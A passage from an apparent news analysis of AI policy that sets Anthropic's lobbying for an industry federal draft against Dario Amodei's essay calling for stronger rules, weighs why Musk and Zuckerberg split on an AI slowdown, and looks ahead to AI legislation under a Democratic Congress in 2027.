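The company's lobbying is harder to reconcile with sincere relief. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. A month later, Amodei asked for states to be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and for the government to have much wider power to block models. Bullock considers it implausible that Anthropic supported the draft by mistake.

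Karpf's explanation doesn't account for everyone. If a slowdown mainly protects the leaders, companies that are behind should oppose it. Zuckerberg did, but Musk endorsed it. Musk may have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, and Zuckerberg may have feared that new rules would make catching up harder. A company's place in the race therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will endorse a slowdown.

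Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. An opportunity may come soon, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Trump may refuse to sign a bill, but the companies' lobbyists will have to decide what to ask for before it reaches him.
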